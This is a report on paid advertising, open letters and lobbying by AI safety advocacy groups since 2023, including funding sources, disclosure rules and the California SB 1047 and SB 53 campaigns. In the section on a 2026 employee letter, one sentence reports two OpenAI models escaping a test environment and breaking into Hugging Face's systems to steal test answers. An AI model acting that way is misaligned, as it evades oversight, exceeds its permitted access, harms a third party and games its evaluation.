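# Paid media campaigns by AI safety advocacy groups since 2023

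## Who buys these campaigns and what public records show

Since 2023, a handful of organisations in the United States and Britain have bought newspaper pages, billboards, television spots, online ads and sponsored videos to warn people about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Some messages support frontier AI bills (bills that put duties on the developers of the most capable AI models), such as California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Others call for a ban on superintelligence (AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) or oppose preemption (federal law that would override or forbid state AI laws).

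Most of the buyers are nonprofits, which the law requires to disclose only some of their spending. As a result, there may be an invoice for some campaigns but only the buyer's own account for others.

### Ads, lobbying and letters

Paid media is space, airtime or a creator's endorsement that an organisation buys to carry its message. Earned media is news coverage or sharing that nobody paid for. A billboard is paid media, but it can also produce earned media if a newspaper prints a photograph of it.

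In an issue ad, the sponsor discusses a policy or bill without asking anyone to vote for or against a candidate. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2024) used a full-page ad to ask California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, and did not mention an election. Grassroots lobbying means urging the public to contact officials, rather than contacting them directly as in ordinary lobbying.

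Public letters are a borderline case of paid media because organisers do not normally buy signatures, but the same groups run letters and ads and use them together. The Future of Life Institute's web page for supporters, *Protect what's human*, offers open letters to sign, action alerts, videos to share and money for people who make content about AI risk. ControlAI, a campaign group, asks British politicians to endorse a text that opens by citing an earlier statement on extinction risk from Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by ControlAI's leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, argues that such a statement brings a brief spike of coverage and then needs a sustained campaign to hold attention (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

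### The buyers and their money

Of these groups, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US charity founded in 2014, has the best-documented finances. FLI's *Finances* names Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as its largest donor by far. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values his 2021 gift of cryptocurrency at $665.8 million, but FLI had less than that available to spend. The tax returns in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* record $670.5 million in contributions for 2021, then losses on asset sales of about $124 million that year and $90 million the next. Most of the remainder left FLI's own accounts in 2022, when it recorded $379 million in expenses.

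The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 attribute 99% of revenue to one unnamed donor. They also list $45.2 million in grants from the Lightcone Foundation, out of total revenue of $45.4 million. Lightcone is a related body, and FLI's executive director sits on its board. The accounts don't name Buterin, but FLI describes part of his gift as an endowment, so the money probably still came from him originally. FLI takes no money from AI companies, and it names Anthropic among those it refuses.

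Another recurring funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who sits on FLI's board and has given to it in the past. His grants to other groups go through a yearly evaluation round, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the results for several buyers of AI safety advertising:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research charity in Berkeley whose leaders argue that superintelligence would kill everyone: $1.607 million, of which $1.392 million was a pledge to match other people's gifts.
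- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the San Francisco charity behind the one-sentence statement on extinction risk of 2023: $289,000. Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund: $772,000.
- Encode, a nonprofit that grew out of a student movement: $516,000.

These are recommended amounts for general support, not advertising budgets. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington nonprofit led by the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, is not listed among the recipients.

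ControlAI started in October 2023. It works in Britain as a private company limited by guarantee and in the United States as a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, according to its *About Us* page. It does not have to name its donors under either legal form. It asks for donations of $100,000 or more and has no way to accept small ones.

Public First Action, also a 501(c)(4), is the only buyer on this list backed by a large AI developer. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it, and it has three affiliated political committees. By its own count, it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Citation Needed, a project that tracks the technology industry's political money, describes the network as funded chiefly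 by Anthropic and relays the criticism that the company is promoting rules that would suit its business. On the June figures, Anthropic had supplied about a quarter of the money, and the sources of the rest are harder to identify.

### What each kind of body may say

Donors to US charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charities may not support or oppose any candidate and may lobby only within limits. Charities can choose a spending test, which caps lobbying by the largest at $1 million a year and allows at most a quarter of that for grassroots lobbying. The IRS generally treats an appeal to the public as lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it and urges people to act. The cap therefore does not limit how much a charity such as MIRI can spend on billboards that warn of extinction but name no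 bill.

Donors cannot deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4) organization. The organization may lobby without limit, and it may also back candidates as long as that is not its main activity. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* points out that most of such a group's money therefore cannot go to political campaigns. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its ads with them. These differences explain why CAIS keeps a charity for research and education and an Action Fund for work on legislation.

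British charities may campaign for a change in the law if it serves their charitable purpose, but that purpose cannot be political, and they may never back a party. ControlAI is not registered as a charity, so these limits don't apply to it, but its donors get no tax relief. Under separate rules, non-party campaigners, including charities, must notify the Electoral Commission once they spend more than £10,000 in the run-up to a general election on public campaigning that people could reasonably see as an attempt to influence votes. ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024, five months after the last general election, so most of its work there has taken place outside the pre-election period. Britain also bans political advertising on television and radio, which leaves campaigners with posters, print, cinema and the internet.

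### What the records contain

An announced budget is what a group says it will or may spend, while recorded spending is what it did spend according to an official filing, a station's file, a platform's ad library or an invoice. Each type of record covers a different part of that spending.

In California, organisations that employ lobbyists file quarterly reports with the Secretary of State. Each report lists the bills the organisation worked on, its payments to lobbying firms and its other payments to influence legislation, which can include ads urging people to contact legislators. These reports are the most promising place to look for ad spending on a state bill, but the sums cover a whole quarter and often several bills, so readers can rarely work out what one ad cost.

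Federal lobbying reports cover contacts with officials and need not include the cost of ads aimed at the public. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists the lobbyists' names, the chamber they approached and a subject no more specific than AI policy. FLI's filings, all made through the law firm Dentons, total about $450,000 up to March 2026, according to Congress.wiki. FLI's accounts list $5.8 million for marketing and communications in 2025 alone, roughly thirteen times as much, but do not break it down by campaign.

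British lobbying records are even thinner. The official register covers hired consultants but not an organisation's own staff, and ministers publish their meetings but ordinary members of Parliament do not. For example, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza and co-authors from a group that works with ControlAI, reports that official disclosures show about one ministerial meeting for ControlAI, while the organisation itself counted more than 160 meetings with politicians.

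US television stations must keep a public political file, which is the closest record to a receipt for these ads. A 2002 law, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has written into its rules, extends this duty beyond candidates to any request for airtime on a "political matter of national importance". Under *47 C.F.R. § 73.1943*, such matters include national legislative issues, and the station must record whether it accepted the request, what rate it charged and when the ad ran. The station must also name the buyer, a contact and the buyer's chief executives or directors, and list every candidate and national issue in the ad, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019). Stations post orders online within about a day and invoices as soon as they prepare them, according to Lerman Senter, another law firm.

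Public records may not show what an ad about a state bill cost. The standard disclosure form has a box for ads about a state or local issue with no national element, as seen in a completed copy posted by Ziply Fiber (2022). A station that accepts that description does not have to publish the rate. An ad for SB 1047 on a Californian channel could plausibly qualify.

The folder for WJLA, the ABC station in Washington, in the FCC's *Political Files* has two documents on FLI, both from the morning of 12 September 2024: a disclosure form and what appears to be an order, with the estimate number 13717. The listing shows that FLI sought airtime, but not whether an ad ran or whether FLI paid for one. It also doesn't include the amount or the subject. The subject may have been SB 1047, which was then awaiting Newsom's decision, but a Washington station would be an unusual choice for lobbying a governor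 in Sacramento, and FLI also had federal business.

Super PACs report their donors and their spending on candidates to the Federal Election Commission. These filings show that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First PAC, one of the committees tied to Public First Action, as reported in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Issue ads that name no candidate generally do not appear in them.

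Filings also don't show where the money originally came from when the donor is a nonprofit. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to its Democratic-leaning committee, whose reports name only Public First Action as the source. In April 2026 Anthropic was the group's only disclosed donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and the company had barred its gift from being used to influence federal elections. The $10 million must therefore have come from someone else. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* argues that donor privacy does little harm when a nonprofit educates the public, but more when the nonprofit funds committees that would otherwise have to name their backers. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) uses the usual term, "dark money", for election spending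 whose sources stay hidden.

Google and Meta publish searchable archives of political ads that list each ad's sponsor, its dates, and ranges for spending and impressions (the number of times it appeared on a screen). Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, drew on Google's archive to analyse more than 300 online video campaigns. Google's US archive mainly covers ads about candidates, officeholders, parties and ballot measures, so an ad that warns about superintelligence and names no politician can run without any published spending figure. Meta's archive also includes ads on a list of social issues, though AI is not a separate category.

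Newspapers, billboard owners and cinemas have no comparable duty to publish what an issue advertiser paid. The ad libraries also don't cover fees that an organisation pays directly to a YouTube creator. In all these cases, the price is public only if the buyer or seller chooses to disclose it.

### Five levels of evidence

Claims about these campaigns can concern money spent, people reached, actions taken, opinions changed or laws changed, listed from easiest to hardest to support with evidence. These kinds of claim are easy to confuse.

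An ad budget is a poor guide to how many people the ads reach. Miotti and colleagues have announced that they would spend $16 million on ads if donors gave ControlAI $50 million a year. They expect the $16 million to buy between 700 million and 5.3 billion impressions, depending on ad prices. The number of impressions also doesn't show how many people saw the ads, since by their arithmetic the same volume of advertising could reach every American adult about three times or 5% of adults about sixty times.

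Messages and signatures are firmer evidence because someone had to act, but the counts need careful reading. About 30,000 ControlAI supporters have sent more than 200,000 messages to lawmakers. FLI's page for supporters gives two different totals for signatories to its 2023 letter, more than 33,000 and 31,810.

Neither figure measures whether anyone changed their mind, because people who write to a legislator about extinction may have been worried before they saw an ad. That would require measuring the persuasion effect, which is the difference in opinion between people who saw a message and comparable people who did not. ControlAI's leaders expect each additional viewing to have some effect even after dozens, but concede that academic research does not support this.

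Changes in law are public, but it is hard to show who caused them. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Advertisers backed both bills, but SB 53 was narrower, and some of the industry's opposition had softened by then.

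## Public letters, from the 2023 call for a pause to the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence

FLI published the first of three widely signed letters in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. CAIS published a one-sentence statement that May, and FLI published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the CAIS statement, which asked for no particular action.

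### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable pause that covered every key developer, and for a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI. It did not ask for a halt to AI development in general.

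That is concrete for an open letter, but the threshold was vague because nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that the computation used in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some limit, though it did not propose a number.

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. Someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and some users maliciously added the names of people who had not signed. FLI tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

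More than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed the pause letter by the time of the first press reports. On 31 March, Akhil (2023) put the total above 30,000 in the FLI newsletter *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* and asked more than 25,000 subscribers to sign and share the letter. FLI's later totals are only slightly higher, so few people seem to have signed after the first burst of coverage. There is no public figure for any paid promotion.

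The *Financial Times*, *Wired* and *The New York Times* covered the letter. FLI also pointed to two events from the same week. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a separate nonprofit, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. Of the two, FLI credits its letter with contributing only to UNESCO's appeal.

The labs did not pause. FLI had argued that they would privately welcome a break but feared losing ground to competitors, and that a commitment by all of them would remove that fear. But few people at the leading labs signed the letter, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The AI commentator thezvi, who had declined to sign, complains in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that opponents have used the letter for years to mock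 anyone who worries about advanced AI, as if all such people had wanted a pause in 2023.

### One sentence on extinction

CAIS released its statement on 30 May 2023. The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not name a law or agency, or set a deadline.

CAIS deliberately kept the statement short. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that a list of thirty possible interventions would have diluted the message, and that one sentence could unite experts who disagreed about the exact dangers or the remedies. He also wanted to correct the belief, common even among AI researchers, that only a handful of people held such fears. The preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes, describes the difficulty of voicing concern about the most severe risks and presents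 the statement as a way to overcome it.

Recruitment began with a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about AI. The statement then spread to employees of the major labs. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed at launch, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. FLI's trouble with signatures in March had shown that such checks were worthwhile. The release also cited a recent poll, which CAIS did not present as its own, in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. There is no record of spending on promotion for this statement either.

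Much of the official attention that AI received that spring came before the statement. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier in May, and Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that the risks justified government intervention. A week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The statement the company heads signed was close to what they had been saying in public. It remained a reference point, though, and ControlAI later based its text for British politicians on it.

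### A prohibition with two conditions

FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It sets two conditions for lifting the ban: wide agreement among scientists that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

The pause proposed in 2023 had a minimum length and an expected end. The ban proposed in 2025 has no end date, and would stay in place until those who want to build superintelligence show that they have the agreement of both scientists and the public. It would apply to development itself, so a company could not legally build such a system in secret, even if it never released it.

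The 2025 call for a ban doesn't specify who would impose it, in which countries, or how inspectors would enforce it. It requires a scientific consensus that development "will be" safe, a forecast about a technology nobody has built, and includes no rule for deciding which scientists count. A poll, a referendum or a vote in Congress might each count as the required public buy-in. One reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever had both such a consensus and public buy-in.

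Even the definition of superintelligence varies. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Statement on Superintelligence* defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the web date is later than the launch), requires it to outperform all humans at only "most" cognitive tasks. An AI that beat every human at mathematics, programming and law, but not at managing people, might meet only the looser definition.

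The signatories disagree about whether their demand is a ban. Russell, who signed, told FLI that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. FLI's newsletter announced it under the headline *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The demand is for a "prohibition", which in plain English means a ban, although Russell is right that it is conditional. It also doesn't cover ordinary AI, and FLI and several signatories made a point of praising AI tools for medicine, energy and education.

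The signature count passed 15,000 on the first day and neared 65,000 by the next monthly newsletter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The statement's page has shown 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. By autumn 2026, FLI's *Artificial Intelligence* listed 134,015. Unlike the pause letter, this one kept gaining signatures long after news coverage faded. FLI had asked its roughly 60,000 newsletter subscribers to sign and share it, and the YouTube channel Siliconversations made a video urging viewers to sign. FLI's spending on promotion is unknown because its accounts do not break down marketing costs by campaign.

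### The poll behind the statement

FLI released a survey with the statement. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) covers 2,000 US adults, who answered between 29 September and 5 October 2025 after reading short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. FLI gives these main results:

- On superhuman AI, 64% said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.
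- On expert-level AI, 40% wanted a halt until it is proven safe and controllable, and 17% wanted it never developed.
- On the general approach, 73% favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development, while 5% wanted either kind of AI "as quickly as possible".

The 64% therefore combines people who would accept superhuman AI under the right conditions with people who would never accept it. Hardin reports the figure as if they all held the first view. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, went further, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently subtracted the 5% who chose the fastest answer from 100%, which counts the 31% who chose neither that answer nor the cautious ones as opponents.

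The survey's questions also differed from the statement. The survey's "proven safe" is a stricter test than the statement's scientific consensus, and the results include no question on a legal prohibition or public buy-in. A respondent might well think companies should wait without wanting a law that forces them to. The survey is good evidence that few Americans want AI developed as fast as possible, but weaker evidence that two-thirds support the text FLI asked people to sign.

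### From Steve Bannon to Nobel laureates

American voters tend to associate causes with a party, and FLI arranged its list of signatories to show support from both. The first five names on the statement's front page were the AI scientists Bengio, Hinton and Russell and the businessmen Steve Wozniak of Apple and Richard Branson of Virgin. The next five were, in order, Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama; and the former Democratic congressman Joe Crowley.

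Signatories further down the list included evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, Prince Harry and Meghan, and five Nobel laureates, a number that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) soon raised to eight. Each group included people whom a different audience might trust. FLI presented the pairing of Bannon and Rice as a sign that AI safety was one of the few issues bringing left and right together.

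The list got the message into conservative media. Fox covered the statement, and Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, ran its own report. The Associated Press, CNBC and *The Guardian* also covered it. Support among people in office is harder to find. FLI counted seven former members of Congress from both parties, and thezvi quotes one sitting member among the signers, the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, but their companies kept working towards more capable systems.

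### Are such statements too vague to be useful?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, made the sharpest criticism. According to thezvi, he called the statement counterproductive and silly because any actual policy to carry it out "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that a ban in one country would only move the work elsewhere, while a worldwide ban would need a global body with enormous power over computing, which could be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed the criticism and described the text as a "Stop AI" letter.

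Ball objected most to the conditions. He said he would have kept quiet about a demand never to build superintelligence, but could not see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasts until someone shows the technology is safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed the conditions were a concession to people like Ball.

The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of values because, in his view, they create common knowledge, meaning that people who share a concern learn that many others share it and that those others know it too. Specific plans, he argued, can come afterwards. FLI gives the same aim in its preamble. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which he said campaigners were right to want banned before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that limits on child labour are far easier to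 put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagree about what superintelligence would be.

Tegmark's child labour example shows that a demand can be legitimate before anyone has drafted the law. It doesn't address Ball's point about enforcement, because a country could ban child labour without first persuading its rivals to do the same. But Ball doesn't say what should happen if superintelligence becomes possible before anyone has a safe way to control it. thezvi presses him on this, and adds that those who call the statement dangerous mostly expect no superintelligence for years, in which case a sensible ban would change little in the meantime.

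The earlier letters offer some evidence on this dispute. The pause letter was the most specific of the three, and the companies it addressed did not pause. The CAIS statement asked for almost nothing, and those companies' chief executives signed it because they could do so without changing their plans. More specific demands attract fewer signatures, but even a long list of signatures can't replace a policy that someone is willing to enforce.

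### Two texts from 2026

FLI tried to combine breadth with detail in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), released on 4 March. It had convened about 90 people at a New Orleans hotel, on 26–28 January according to the agenda, *Keep The Future Human* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). In *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), participants said that Tegmark had invited them and that they didn't know who else was coming until they walked in. FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. It also wrote the preamble and ran the accompanying poll with Tavern Research. As the organiser, FLI was most likely the main funder, but the cost of the meeting and the poll is not public.

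One of the declaration's 33 principles repeats the 2025 demand on superintelligence almost word for word. Others cover child safety, monopolies, labels for AI-generated content and criminal penalties for executives. Supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and, again, Bannon, Beck and Rice. A teachers' union that might never campaign on extinction can support rules about chatbots and children. FLI linked the launch to its television campaign, but Joe Allen of the group Humans First, who attended the meeting, told Nguyen that no amount of money or media could engineer such a movement.

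The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) was worded more like the 2025 statement. In it, 69% of 1,004 likely voters agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and 9% disagreed. The poll ran online on 19 and 20 February and had a margin of error of 4.7 points. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding principles in surveys, so the 69% figure probably overstates firm support. A broader question asked voters to choose between a human-centred approach with strong oversight and fast, lightly regulated progress, and 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Donald Trump's chose the human-centred approach.

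The second text of 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from employees of AI companies and was published on 28 July. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, supported it, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Its funders and cost are not known. It opened with 1,134 employee signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and had 1,324 by 2 August, according to a count quoted in Willison (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. Anthropic employees made up a little under half of the early signatories.

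The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI does the work of AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their letter followed an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls the letter's wording "slightly vague".

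This letter's vagueness let people who disagreed about whether to slow down agree to prepare for a slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi considers it about as strong as a letter with those signatories could be. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose leaders want a halt, thought it played down the danger. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the company heads who signed "could just stop." The employees had already written in the letter that competition deters any one company or country from slowing down alone. FLI had given much the same explanation in 2023.

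Ball, who had since joined OpenAI, also signed. He wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. That fits his 2025 criticism, which was largely that FLI had named a goal without a workable means of reaching it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. A day after its release, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

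## Ads for California's SB 1047 and SB 53

FLI and CAIS wrote their public letters for AI companies and the world at large. In California they were promoting a bill, SB 1047, and by September 2024 they had only Governor Newsom left to persuade. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. Supporters paid for at least two ads for SB 1047 and no known ads for SB 53.

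### What the two bills required

The California Legislature passed the final text of SB 1047, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), at the end of August. The bill covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the risks, add reasonable safeguards and submit to outside audits, according to a later analysis for the Legislature. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

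In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that helps write and promote it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the CAIS Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action, an economic policy group that wants tighter rules for large technology companies. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* credits the sponsors with many of the bill's specifics and much of its support. FLI backed the bill but did not sponsor it.

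SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they apply national and international standards and industry best practices, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). They must also report the most critical safety incidents to the state. The law protects employees who reveal serious dangers, and it sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. According to a Senate floor analysis for the California Legislature, Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 as they had SB 1047, but the Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund as a sponsor.

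### The campaign for SB 1047

The campaign started with letters, while legislators were still debating the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* went to Newsom and the leaders of both houses on 7 August 2024. The professors stressed how little the bill demanded. It had no licensing scheme, let companies assess their own risks, and did not make them automatically liable for a disaster. Opponents had said start-ups would leave the state. The professors replied that few start-ups could afford a $100 million model, and that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

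The Senate gave its final approval on 29 August, and Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bill. After the vote, supporters wrote almost everything with him as the intended reader.

On Monday 9 September 2024, a plane circled the Capitol in Sacramento from four to seven in the afternoon with a banner that read "GOV NEWSOM: SIGN SB 1047 INTO LAW TODAY". It also flew over Interstate 80, where commuters could read the banner. Economic Security California Action's *SB 1047 Takes Flight!* (2024) offered reporters an interview and a photograph of the flight, which suggests that the group wanted press coverage at least as much as the governor's attention. The group did not say what the flight cost.

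On the same day, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a letter asking Newsom to sign the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI had written letters against it, so many of the signatories were publicly contradicting their current or former employers.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) probably ran its full-page ad that month as well. FLI addressed Newsom by name, told him that the world looks to California for groundbreaking AI, and closed with "Protect the public. Protect innovation. Sign SB1047today." A governor can't sign a bill until the legislature passes it, so the ad almost certainly appeared between the end of August and the veto. It also directed readers to FLI's page on AI safety, which FLI announced as new in its newsletter after the veto, *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech*.

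FLI's online copy of the best-known ad for SB 1047 has no newspaper name, date or price on it, and neither of FLI's newsletters from those weeks mentions the ad. These sources therefore don't show what it cost or who could have seen it. In the text, FLI appealed to Newsom's pride in the state's industry and invited him to lead, without mentioning extinction, weapons or the bill's opponents.

Other supporters made more personal appeals. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) published letters from the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, a committee that helps elect progressive women in California. NOW's president reminded Newsom that women had voted for him "time and time again", partly because he had resisted lobbyists on reproductive rights and equal pay. SAG-AFTRA described its members'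 experience of pornographic deepfakes and stolen likenesses. SB 1047 was not meant to solve either problem, but the union called it a measured first step towards protecting its members and the public.

On 17 September, ParentsTogether Action (2024), which says it represents more than three million families, began its letter to Newsom with the words "As a parent yourself". In another letter, Hollywood actors and directors, including Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda and J. J. Abrams, thanked him for recently signing two bills on digital replicas of performers and said that SB 1047 was about protecting everyone. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS told The Verge that the bill could be Newsom's "Pat Brown moment", a reference to the governor who signed a pioneering law on car exhaust in 1966. On 26 September, three days before the veto, Economic Security California Action's *Newsom's Next Bold Move* (2024) described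 the bill as a chance for him to cement his legacy on the national stage.

The advocates needed to convince Governor Gavin Newsom, who had national ambitions, that signing would look better than a veto. They didn't need to win over the average Californian. They appealed to Newsom as a father, a friend of women's groups and a possible successor to Pat Brown.

The sponsors also tried to recruit online creators. With two weeks left, *Help spread the word!*, a page on the campaign's website, asked influencers to record a video, even just 30 seconds long, calling on Newsom to sign, and to tell other influencers about the campaign. It offered custom talking points, a draft script and feedback on the video, but did not mention payment. This suggests the drive relied on volunteers and was not paid media, though a paid creator reading a sponsor's script would have sounded much the same. The sponsors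 did not publish how many videos were made or how many people watched them.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action reported in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that more than 4,000 supporters had called the governor's office in September and that more than 7,000 people had signed a petition by the advocacy group Accountable Tech. They also counted over 70 academics, 120 employees of frontier AI companies and 180 artists among the bill's backers. The calls averaged about 140 a day, enough for the staff who answer the phones to notice. But the figures come from the campaign itself, and there is no way to tell how many callers had seen an ad. Some callers may have been responding to other appeals, since FLI had also asked its 43,000 newsletter subscribers to act in the final week.

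### The opponents' lobbyists and ads

More than 150 companies, trade groups, investors and individuals opposed SB 1047. They outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a Senate analysis's tally, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that more than 130 start-up founders and Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, signed a letter claiming that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". The bill's sponsors had a website for letters of support. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google, Apple and Amazon help to fund, compiled quotations criticizing the bill on a page titled *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*.

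The opponents also hired people who knew Governor Newsom. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney, according to The American Prospect. Newsom had attended Kinney's birthday party during the pandemic, in breach of the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California, hired someone else with close ties to Newsom. OpenAI had already hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*.

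On 15 August, eight of California's Democrats in Congress also urged Newsom, a fellow Democrat, to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called it "ill informed" the next day. The American Prospect calculated that three of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had together received more than $2.7 million over their careers from leading AI companies, AI investors and those firms' employees. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley, so the donations may reflect their districts as much as their motives.

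Less is known about the opponents' advertising. Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that a16z urged voters to lobby against the bill, but gives no sum for ads. The best-documented ads against AI regulation from that year came from the American Edge Project, which has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* reports, based on Meta's ad library, that the group spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 ads between February and June. It also reports that 6 to 7.5 million people viewed them, although the figure probably counts impressions rather than people.

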